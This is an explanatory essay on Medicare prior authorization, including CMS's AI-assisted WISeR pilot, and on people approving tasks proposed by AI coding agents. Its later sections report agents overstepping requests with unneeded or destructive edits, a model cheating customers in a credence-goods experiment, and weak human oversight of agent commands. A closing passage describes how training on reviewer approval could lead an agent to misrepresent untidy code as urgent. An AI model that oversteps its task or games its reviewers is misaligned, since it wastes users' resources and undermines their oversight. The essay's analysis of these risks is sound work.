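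Another remedy is to exempt doctors whose requests the insurer nearly always approves. UnitedHealth has such a program, and traditional Medicare has adopted a rule that lets some equipment suppliers qualify for an exemption with an approval rate of at least 90 percent. Reviewing these providers takes time and prevents few unneeded services. They may become less careful once they know nobody is checking, so an insurer would still need to audit some of their cases.

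Exemptions also complicate public reporting. Since 2026, insurers have had to publish which services need approval and what share of requests they approve, refuse and approve after appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 77 of 1,000 requests, then exempts doctors who accounted for 500 of the requests and only five of the refusals. Its refusal rate nearly doubles, from 7.7 to 14.4 percent, even though its patients face slightly fewer refusals. Figures for each service, including refusals per member, would be more useful. CMS is testing data collection by service and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

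In June 2025, insurers covering most Medicare Advantage members also made a voluntary pledge to improve prior authorization. There are no measured results yet for the pledge, the shorter deadline, public reporting or the exemptions. Requests per member fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, after UnitedHealth and other insurers had reduced the number of services that needed approval, but without a comparison group it is unclear whether those reductions caused the fall.

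Repeating the Inspector General's audit with a larger random sample would be a more direct test of whether the share of wrongful refusals has fallen since 2019. Another sample of only 247 cases couldn't reliably detect a small improvement.

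## AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare, 2026

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly two prior authorization decisions per member, while traditional Medicare made about one for every 50 beneficiaries, according to AcademyHealth (2026). In January 2026, CMS began testing wider use of prior authorization in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is scheduled to run through 2031. In each state, a technology company reviews requests with the help of AI, and Medicare pays the company a share of the spending that its refusals prevent.

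Induced demand is a more plausible worry here than it was with prescription drugs, because a doctor who recommends an injection for back pain usually earns a fee for giving it. But the reviewer also has a financial incentive, because it earns money by refusing requests.

### How CMS chose the services

In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS explained how it chose which services to include. It wanted elective services that cost more than a review, already had written coverage rules and weren't usually the first treatment for a condition. It also favored services that software could often approve without a person reading the file. It excluded emergency care and treatments such as weekly physical therapy, where repeated requests could delay care.

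The most common of the affected services is the epidural steroid injection, in which a doctor injects an anti-inflammatory drug near the spinal nerves. Others include implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal, and kyphoplasty, an operation for spinal fractures. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had already risen by nearly 700 percent in two years, and a federal advisory commission had flagged kyphoplasty as overused, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

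Accounts of the pilot disagree about how many services it covers. CMS planned for 15, counting each kind of stimulator separately, but apparently held back two: deep brain stimulation and an image-guided operation for narrowing of the lower spine. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* mentions both. That leaves the 13 that CBS News reports. HealthDay (2026) reports 41 without explaining the count, which probably refers to billing codes or some other narrower category, since a single service can have several codes.

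CMS had some evidence that prior authorization would reduce the use of services, but little about AI. After it began requiring approval for five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. This before-and-after comparison spans the pandemic, which may explain part of the drop. CMS called the evidence for AI "nascent" and cited two small tests. In one, an insurer's software processed 88 percent of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. In the other, software accurately predicted which patients a group of physicians would recommend for spinal surgery. The first test measured speed, and the second measured agreement with physicians, who may themselves recommend unneeded surgery.

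### From request to decision

Suppose a woman in Ohio with traditional Medicare has back pain, and her doctor recommends an epidural steroid injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor's office can send her records to the company reviewing Ohio requests for the WISeR pilot or to Medicare's regular claims contractor, which forwards them. The company dismisses the request if basic details are missing. Otherwise, its software compares her records with Medicare's coverage rules, which the pilot doesn't change. The software can approve the injection by itself, but the company can't refuse it until a clinician has reviewed the case. A decision should normally take three days, or two if waiting would endanger her. An approval lasts 120 days.

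If the company refuses, the doctor can add documents and resubmit the request as often as he likes. He can also ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. But he can't appeal until he has notified Harrison that Medicare probably won't pay, given her the injection, sent the bill and had it denied. Many doctors and patients won't take that risk, so a low appeal rate would be poor evidence that the refusals were right.

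The doctor can also skip prior authorization, give the injection and send the bill. The claims contractor then holds the bill while the company asks for Harrison's records. The doctor has 45 days to supply them, and the company then has three days to decide. Harrison gets her treatment without waiting, but the doctor gives it without knowing whether Medicare will pay.

CMS describes prior authorization as optional because of this choice. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called doctors' participation "largely involuntary" in its legal decision of May 12, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), since they must accept one form of review or the other. GAO had found in an earlier report that fewer than 1 percent of Medicare claims underwent manual review, before or after payment.

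The companies were due to begin exempting doctors from both in July 2026 if a doctor had made at least ten requests and the company had approved at least 90 percent of them. A company can then ask an exempt doctor for no more than ten patients' records a year, or 2 percent of cases for a doctor who gives 500 injections a year.

### When refusing pays the reviewer

Medicare's regular contractors receive the cost of their reviews whatever they decide. The WISeR companies earn nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, the formula is:

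payment = average spending × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

- Average spending is what Medicare paid per visit for that service in the state over the previous 12 months, excluding the patient's share.
- The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's regular contractors were already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS uses 3 percent as an example.
- The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for one that earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for any company below that.

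The company loses the payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or if a patient or doctor wins an appeal. If Medicare has already paid, it takes the money back. The company earns only one payment for repeatedly refusing the same request, and it bears the cost of every extra review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this rewards companies for deciding correctly the first time.

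That is true of a refusal the company expects to reverse later, but not of a wrongful refusal that the doctor accepts. In an invented example, an injection costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 3 percent. A refusal that stands earns the company $242.50 at full quality. Having a clinician review it costs the company $30 more than an automatic approval, and each resubmission costs another $50. If doctors get half of the wrongful refusals reversed, the average wrongful refusal still earns the company about $66 after these costs. Wrongful refusals lose money only if doctors get more than about 73 percent of them reversed.

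The quality multiplier changes this less than one might expect. A hypothetical company correctly refuses 1,000 unneeded injections, has none of those refusals reversed, and earns $242,500. It then becomes careless and also refuses 500 needed injections, and doctors get half of those refusals reversed.

| Quality multiplier after the careless refusals | Change in the company's earnings, after costs |
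|---|---|
| 100% | +$33,125 |
| 95% | +$17,969 |
| 90% | +$2,813 |

Even with the lowest multiplier, the company makes a small net gain, while 250 patients go without an injection they needed and another 250 wait for theirs. The financial incentive to refuse is stronger for expensive services. For a $20,000 implant, wrongful refusals are profitable unless doctors get more than 98 percent of them reversed, though doctors would presumably contest these refusals harder than they would for an injection.

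CMS has stronger penalties than the multiplier. It audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, and it can withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot. The risk of losing five more years of business may well make a company careful. But the deterrent depends on CMS finding wrongful refusals, a task that falls mostly to doctors under the payment formula.

The formula also leaves out the cost of any care the patient gets instead. If Harrison has back surgery because she couldn't get the injection, Medicare pays for the surgery and the company keeps its $242.50. A Medicare Advantage insurer has a stronger motive to refuse in one respect, because it keeps the whole saving, but it would also have to pay for the surgery.

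GAO thought the method of payment could affect which claims Medicare paid. It also concluded that CMS had effectively transferred the decisions to the companies, because the regular contractors must follow what the companies decide. The legal question required GAO to judge what the pilot might do, and it had no data on wrongful refusals. It said the actual effect on coverage decisions was still unclear.

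### A rushed start

CMS announced the pilot in June 2025 and launched it about six months later. Its letters to the companies from the first three months became public in October 2026, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters to four of the six companies.

On February 6, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients in Arizona. Innovaccer was due to open its website for Ohio requests on January 5. CMS gave it another month, but the site still wasn't working by the new deadline, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. Ohio doctors could still send requests through Medicare's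 regular contractor, though CMS warned in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that this might take longer than 72 hours.

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule, having joined about a month after the others. It said its problems were technical, hadn't affected the clinical reviews and had ended by February 28. These explanations are plausible for late letters and broken websites, but they don't cover the complaint against Virtix Health, the Washington company, whose letters to doctors were sometimes blank or incomplete. In March, CMS also questioned whether Virtix's "denial patterns" followed the program's guidance. The released records contain no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

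The best data on delays come from 16 Washington hospitals and appear in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, an April 2026 report by the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. Hanson reads the report as showing that approval alone took four to eight weeks. But *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver 2026), a critical essay by a health policy researcher, cites the same report as showing that approvals took as long as 15 to 20 days and that total waits were two to four times as long as before. Patients used to wait about two weeks for a procedure, so four to eight weeks is more likely to be the total wait. Hospitals lose income when procedures are delayed, and the report's title shows that it was written to criticize the program, but CMS's own letters make long delays easy to believe.

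Some patients had trouble getting treatment. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an epidural. He told KFF Health News, in a report CBS News published, that in 2026 he made the trip twice before getting his injection, and that he might go to Kansas in the future. A New Jersey physician said one patient had already gone to the hospital for more expensive care when the approval arrived. Some doctors also waited to be paid for procedures they had done. In May, a pain specialist near Phoenix was still owed money for nine epidurals.

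The head of Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, gave a more favorable figure, an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval. That figure leaves out every case in which the company thought the data didn't support approval, including any it got wrong, so it isn't an overall approval rate.

### What happened to the number of procedures

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records covering more than 310 million patients at about 2,200 hospitals and 49,300 clinics. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared traditional Medicare patients' monthly use of the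 targeted services in the six pilot states with use in the other 44 states and the District of Columbia, before the pilot (2024 and 2025) and after it began (January to June 2026).

| Service | Change per state per month | Overall change | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% | About −21% | About −9% |
| Other targeted services | −56.3 | −19.5% | −21% | −18% |

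Over six months in six states, the changes come to about 3,900 fewer injections and 2,000 fewer of the other procedures in this database. The true total is larger because many practices don't use Epic's software.

Neprash and Barnett also checked services that CMS had planned to include but never did, and found no significant change. This helps rule out a general decline in the pilot states. But if those services were deep brain stimulation and the image-guided spinal operation, the check could have missed a moderate fall, because both are probably much less common than epidural injections.

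More importantly, the database may well omit companies set up to bill Medicare for skin substitutes, because its records come from hospitals and clinics that use a particular kind of software. If such companies stopped billing in the pilot states, as many ambulance companies did under the earlier program, the study would miss some of the pilot's best results. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded the research. One researcher disclosed ties to it, and the other disclosed ties to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts.

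The researchers can't say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, or how much of the fall came from refusals, the sentinel effect or paperwork. If a patient like Curry crossed into Kansas for an injection, it might also count as missing in Oklahoma.

### Why the effect on injections faded

The university's account gives two possible explanations for the smaller fall in the second quarter, and both could be true. The companies and clinics may have fixed the initial problems with the new process, or doctors may have gradually learned how to meet the requirements. Barnett, a physician, said that doctors seemed to be adapting rapidly and questioned whether the extra work would justify "relatively little change in who gets care."

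The first explanation fits the letters. Genzeon, Zyter and Innovaccer all had serious trouble in January and February, and at least Genzeon and Zyter said they had fixed most of it by spring. The second explanation would help explain why injections recovered more than the other services, since a pain clinic that requests injections every day learns what the company wants sooner than a surgeon who occasionally implants a stimulator. Learning could mean that doctors choose patients more carefully, or only that they describe the same patients in the right words, which would increase approvals without improving care.

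Postponed treatment could also make the effect appear to fade faster than it did. The study's figures imply about 2,190 injections per state per quarter before the pilot, so a 21 percent fall means about 460 fewer injections in the first quarter, and a 9 percent fall means about 200 fewer in the second. If backlogs had merely delayed 100 of those 460 injections from March to April, the falls without that delay would have been about 16 percent and 14 percent, and the effect would have barely faded. Data for the second half of 2026 should help settle this, since the early backlogs will matter less by then. The exemptions will complicate the comparison, because they remove review from the doctors who already had nearly all their requests approved.

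To find out whether patients were worse off, researchers would need to follow those who didn't get the injections. CMS has said it may track signs that the original problem persists, such as more surgery or new prescriptions for pain medicine. An independent review of a random sample of refusals, like the Inspector General's in Medicare Advantage, would show how many were wrong, but not what happened to patients whose doctors never requested authorization.

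### What a clinician's signature adds

CMS's main answer to fears about AI is that the software can't refuse a request on its own, because a clinician must review every refusal. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) calls this review a second opinion, but it is a weaker check than the examinations in the surgical programs. The clinician never meets the patient and reads the same file the software has already processed. A clinician who relies on a wrong summary from the software won't catch the error.

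TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics argue clinicians with heavy workloads will often defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. EFF also cites research in which AI recommendations influenced human reviewers. Pathologists in the earlier experiment likewise moved towards an opinion they had been shown, but that opinion supposedly came from a colleague, and people may trust software more or less than they trust a colleague.

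Even partial deference to the software can greatly increase wrongful refusals. Suppose the software recommends refusing treatment to 100 patients who need it. A clinician working independently would overturn 80 of those recommendations, leaving 20 wrongful refusals. A clinician who deferred to the software and withheld half of those objections would overturn only 40, and wrongful refusals would triple to 60. In both cases, the company's records would show that a clinician reviewed every refusal.

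Some complaints from the pilot suggest the check has failed at least occasionally. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said the company refused a spinal procedure because of numbness, though he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor said he requested a neck injection but received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. Doctors suspect AI invented or garbled these details. The head of Humata said he hadn't heard of any such errors. People can also misread charts, so the mistakes don't prove that AI was at fault. But if the doctors' accounts are accurate, a clinician should have caught both mistakes.

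The reviewing clinician works for a company that earns money only if the clinician agrees with the refusal. Even if clinicians never think about this, managers can put pressure on them through the number of cases they assign or how they treat those who often overrule the software. CMS requires clinicians to have relevant expertise, but its guide contains no minimum review time and no instruction to form a view before seeing the software's output.

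State laws have much the same limitation. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also bars insurers' software from basing its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. This second rule goes further than requiring a signature because it restricts the basis for the decision. It targets tools like nH Predict, which estimates a patient's needs from other patients' records. In the blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, Kuzma (2026) reports that three of the pilot states, Washington, Texas and Arizona, also forbid refusals by AI alone. These laws are aimed at insurers, and WISeR is a federal program, but CMS's rule already meets their basic requirement.

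The pilot departs further from the usual rules on how reviewers are paid. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator* points out that prior authorization laws generally restrict paying reviewers according to what they decide. Such a restriction may protect patients better than a required signature does, because it removes a financial reason to deny requests.

CMS could measure whether the clinicians are a real check on the software by asking how often each of them overrules it and how long they spend on a case. If they very rarely overrule it, the software might be excellent, or nobody might be reading the files. To find out which, CMS could have other clinicians judge a random sample of the same requests without seeing the software's recommendation. Its audits already compare decisions with the coverage rules, and publishing the error rate for refusals would be more informative than repeating that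 a person reviewed each one.

### The pilot in Congress

In May, GAO found that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The Department of Health and Human Services had argued that the notice was only guidance. Under the Congressional Review Act, the finding let opponents use a special procedure to seek a repeal vote. Senator Ron Wyden, one of four senators who had asked for GAO's opinion, introduced a resolution. On July 16, the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking it up (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

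Opposition in the House was less partisan. On June 9, the Republican-led Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would bar CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The spending bill that contained it stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left the pilot running.

That law expires on December 11, 2026, giving Congress another chance to stop the pilot in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3 and could try again, though the president could veto a repeal. CMS still plans to add services, according to internal documents that EFF obtained.

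## People approving the tasks an AI agent proposes

In the WISeR pilot, doctors propose treatments and AI helps review them. With coding agents, the AI proposes work and a person decides whether it goes ahead.

Suppose Greta Harrison runs an online shop whose order form sometimes shows the wrong delivery date. She asks a coding agent to fix the error, and it does so by changing three lines. It then tells her that the code handling her orders is fragile and offers to rewrite all of it. The rewrite is a proposed task, meaning work beyond the user's request that an agent suggests or asks permission to do.

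Harrison could see that the date was wrong and can see that it is now right. She can't tell whether the old code would ever have caused her trouble, and if she accepts the rewrite, she will never find out. This makes the rewrite a credence good, like her gallbladder operation. It is unneeded if she would have declined it had she known the code as well as a good programmer would.

The agent collects no fee, but the company that sells it may profit from unneeded tasks if it charges by the amount of text the model reads and writes. With a flat subscription, those tasks cost the company money. So the company shares a surgeon's financial motive to recommend unneeded work only under some pricing plans.

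### Safe, well done or needed

Harrison could ask whether the rewrite is safe, whether the agent will do it well, and whether she needs it. She may not need it even if it is safe and done well.

Permission prompts are mostly about safety. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or modified a file. During a code rewrite, a user might approve dozens of these steps without being asked whether to do the rewrite at all, a bit like a patient who is asked to approve each instrument but not the operation.

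Code reviewers mostly check whether the work is good. A developer submits a pull request, a set of changes for colleagues to accept or reject, and the colleagues look for defects and learn how the code is changing. They can also object that nobody needed the change, but by then an agent has already written it. The objection comes too late to prevent the work, much like retrospective review of a hospital bill, which happens after the treatment.

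Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts. Approving a plan comes closest to prior authorization, since the user sees the whole job and can still stop it with little work lost.

### Unneeded work by coding agents

Coding agents often change code that they should leave alone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports for bugs that had already been fixed, so the agents should have left the code unchanged. Agents using five different models still edited it in 35 to 65 percent of cases, not counting changes to tests or documentation. Agents sometimes made edits even after establishing that the bug was gone. Giving one model more time to reason had no significant effect.

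It helped to tell the agents to reproduce the bug first and to make no change if there was nothing to fix. But when the code contained a partial or incorrect fix, the same instruction made agents more likely to leave the code unchanged.

| Share of cases, without → with the instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Edited code that was already fixed | 35% → 20% | 40% → 12% |
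| Edited code that still needed a fix | 29% → 19% | 23% → 6% |
| Fixed the code that still needed it | 9% → 6% | 5% → 3% |

The skipped edits resemble wrongful refusals, although most of them would not have fixed the bug. The instruction reduced successful fixes by only two or three per hundred cases, a difference that could be due to chance. It prevented between 15 and 28 unneeded edits per hundred.

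An unneeded rewrite can also break things. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with projects whose instruction files, which tell an agent how to work on the code, no longer matched the code. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Some of those failures may only mean that the tests used a name the agent had removed, but somebody would still have had to sort them out. Claude Code rewrote nothing, and neither did Codex CLI after the researchers added one sentence to its instructions.

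Some agents start work without waiting for approval. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a model continue real coding sessions in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions and requesting no changes. Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. If a user asks why her order form is slow and the agent starts rewriting it, she never gets a proposal to consider.

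People write unneeded code too. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by agents using 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn and reran the task's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On the main set of tasks, about 11 percent of the blocks in an average agent's patch were unneeded, versus 14 percent for human developers. Under a stricter check, which also compared the program's behavior with and without the block, agents had the higher share. That check may have favored the developers because it used their own solution as a reference.

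Of the agents' unneeded blocks of code that were checked, 89 percent changed what the program did. Having agents audit their own changes is only a partial remedy. When Goel and colleagues tried this, the agents found 36 percent of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code they flagged was needed.

All of these experiments began with a user's request or question. They show that agents do unneeded work, but they don't show how often agents propose another job after finishing one, or what share of those proposals the user needs.

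### When a sale is at stake

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a seller of credence goods. The model played an expert who knows whether a customer has a big or a small problem and then chooses a treatment and a price. When it was given no objective or told to maximize its own payoff, it cheated whenever the rules allowed it. Only 15 to 20 percent of human experts in the same game overcharged.

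The model mostly cheated in ways other than overtreatment, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds that Harrison's agent will sell her a rewrite. It gave the cheap treatment to customers who needed the expensive one, or charged for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. The expensive treatment cost the seller three times as much to provide, so overtreatment was seldom profitable. Even when the rules required the model to solve the customer's problem, a self-interested version chose the right treatment and overcharged for it.

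The experiment suggests that how a model treats customers depends heavily on the objective it is given. When Erlei told it to maximize the combined payoff of seller and customer, it generally chose honest treatments, though it still overcharged when the rules held it liable for solving the problem. Human customers also cared about the objective. In one version without rules against cheating, 53 percent of them chose a self-interested model when they couldn't see its objective, compared with 11 percent when they could. Harrison might want to know whether her agent's maker earns more when the agent does more. But coding agents aren't normally told to maximize a payoff, and the model in the experiment dates from 2024.

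Advertising is a more familiar reason for an assistant's owner to influence its recommendations. Google shows ads above, below and sometimes within its AI search summaries, and Microsoft shows them alongside Copilot's answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people often failed to recognize personalized ads embedded in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads.

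This kind of bias may be easy to counter. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A request for a table, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A table helps a shopper because she can compare a sponsored product with its rivals. But Harrison is choosing between a rewrite and no rewrite, and a table that the agent fills in would depend on the same judgement she is trying to check.

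### How people use the approve button

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automated check as the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the prompts. That rate doesn't show carelessness by itself, since most commands are routine. The obstetricians in the Latin American trial agreed with their colleagues about as often.

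A test with planted commands gave more worrying results. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than Harrison would. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic had a commercial reason to show manual approval in a bad light, but the bias would have to be large for the true refusal rate to be reassuring.

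A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Users rejected 39 percent of plans, however. A plan describes a whole job in ordinary language, and users review it once instead of fifty times. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many plans were unneeded, for the same reason that a nonconfirmation rate doesn't measure unneeded surgery. A user may reject a plan because she wants a different method or has misunderstood a good plan.

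If users refused proposed tasks at the same 3 percent rate as prompts, and one task in ten was unneeded, they would catch at most three of every ten unneeded tasks, even if they never refused a needed one.

### When output doubles

Code review has come under strain at companies where developers use AI heavily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own effect was a 1.46-fold increase. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

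The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. The lower rows of the table are approximate because they are these shares multiplied by the average output per developer.

| Pull requests per active developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 44 |
| Human review with a comment | 8 | 9 |
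| Human review without a comment | 11 | 21 |
| No human review | 2 | 14 |

Human reviewers commented on about as many changes as before. They approved nearly all the extra work without comment or didn't review it. Automated reviewers checked much of it, but Harrison's colleagues can't learn from those reviews whether anyone at the shop wanted the change.

The company's usual measures showed little of this. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the product fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If weak review had let through much more visibly broken code, reverts should have risen faster than output, so these figures are some evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

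High merge rates and low revert rates are poor evidence that review was working. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate, and developers revert only the faults they notice. Defects can stay hidden for months, and code can become harder to maintain without anyone reverting a particular change. The rates are even weaker evidence that the changes were needed. If an agent replaces working code with different working code, a reviewer will probably merge it and nobody will have a reason to revert it. Both rates might have been the same even if every added pull request had been unneeded, just as a hospital's complication rate doesn't show whether the gallbladders it removed were healthy.

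He and colleagues checked whether developers were padding their numbers. Pull requests got larger, and the increase included many features and bug fixes. That makes deliberate padding unlikely, but the researchers acknowledge that none of their checks measures the value of the added code. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Customers who spend like this give a supplier little financial reason to discourage extra work.

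This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, and reviewers elsewhere may do better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. For "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent before coding agents arrived to below 30 percent. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests combining human and AI work closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code had their pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny, although they presumably knew the code least well.

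### What review of a hundred proposals is worth

The net-gain formula from the surgical example also applies to proposed tasks. In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 tasks, ten of them unneeded. A reviewer refuses 60 percent of the unneeded tasks and 5 percent of the needed ones. Each refusal of a needed task costs the user $40, and each review costs $1.

| | $20 averted per catch | $200 averted per catch |
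|---|---|---|
| 6 unneeded tasks stopped | +$120 | +$1,200 |
| 4.5 needed tasks refused | −$180 | −$180 |
| 100 reviews | −$100 | −$100 |
| Net result | −$160 | +$920 |

When tasks are cheap, Harrison would do better to approve them all and accept some waste. Review becomes worthwhile once an unneeded task costs about $47.

The gain in the second column depends on the reviewer paying attention. If he caught only 13.6 percent of unneeded tasks, the rate at which the paid testers caught dangerous commands, the $920 gain would become a loss of $8. Each review may also cost more than $1, which covers one minute of his time at $60 an hour. A minute is enough to notice an alarming command but not to decide whether an order system needs rewriting. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and costs $15, the gain becomes a loss of $480, and review saves money only if an unneeded task costs more than $280.

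Both problems are reasons to have people review only the most expensive tasks. Suppose ten of the 100 proposals would waste $200 each if unneeded, and the other 90 would waste $20 each. One in ten is unneeded in both groups. At $1 per review, checking all 100 loses $52, while checking only the ten expensive ones gains $92. The reviewer is also less likely to start approving requests without reading them when he sees ten instead of 100.

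Cost alone isn't enough of a guide, because a valuable task may also be expensive to refuse. If each wrongful refusal in the second column cost $400 instead of $40, the program would lose $700. Review has a clearer advantage when the task is hard to undo and the refusal is easy to undo. Harrison can decline to delete her old order records today and change her mind next month, but she may not be able to recover them if she approves the deletion by mistake. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, though it promotes automated checks for the rest.

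However, if an agent split a $2,000 rewrite into 100 tasks of $20, none of them would reach the threshold for review. Harrison would need to set her limit on the total cost of related work, and she shouldn't rely on the agent's estimate of that total.

### Could an AI have a sentinel effect?

Surgeons who expect a review may drop doubtful proposals because they lose time, money or standing if the reviewer refuses. A model has no income or reputation of its own to protect, but it could still propose fewer tasks under review if its instructions mention the review or its developer has trained it on reviewers' decisions.

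The closest an AI agent comes to the human sentinel effect is responding to instructions within a task. If Harrison tells the agent that a programmer will check whether each proposal is needed, the agent might make fewer proposals. Lim and Neo note that capable models increasingly recognize artificial tests and adjust their behavior, so some response to review is plausible. The experiment with bug reports also shows that a change in wording can greatly reduce unneeded edits, although that wording allowed the agent to do nothing and didn't mention a reviewer.

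Researchers could measure the effect by giving an agent the same finished jobs many times, mentioning the review in a random half of the runs, and counting the agent's proposals before anyone reviews them. They would also have to judge whether the missing proposals were for needed tasks, because an agent that became more cautious overall would drop needed tasks along with unneeded ones, as the agents with partly fixed code did.

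A within-task effect might fade less than the one in New Jersey in 1963, because an agent that starts each session without memory of earlier ones can't learn from last month's approvals that the reviewer never objects. It might still learn this during a long session if it sees fifty approvals in a row.

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends on whether a reviewer approves a proposed task, the model learns to propose tasks that reviewers approve. This would reduce proposals that reviewers recognize as unneeded, but could increase unneeded proposals that they mistake for needed ones.

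In the invented example below, an approved proposal scores one point, a refused one loses points, and making no proposal scores zero.

| Proposal | Share approved | Average score if a refusal costs 1 point | Average score if a refusal costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, easy to explain | 95% | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Needed, hard to explain | 75% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unneeded, described plainly | 40% | −0.2 | −2.6 |
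| Unneeded, described as urgent | 80% | +0.6 | −0.2 |

With the small penalty, training discourages unneeded work when the agent describes it plainly but rewards the same work when the agent calls it urgent. The agent would tell Harrison that her order code is a security risk when it is only untidy. This can happen without any intent to mislead her, because training makes whatever wording won approval more common. The large penalty removes the false urgency, but it also removes needed tasks that are hard to explain. No penalty in this example removes both kinds of unneeded task while keeping both kinds of needed task, because reviewers approve unneeded work that sounds urgent more often than needed work that is hard to explain.

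As with doctors' requests under WISeR, a rising approval rate could mean that the proposals have improved, or only their descriptions.

Training may already affect how readily agents act. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents edit working code because most of their training tasks require a change, so leaving the code alone rarely earns a reward. They didn't test this explanation, which concerns training on finished tasks rather than on reviewers' verdicts.

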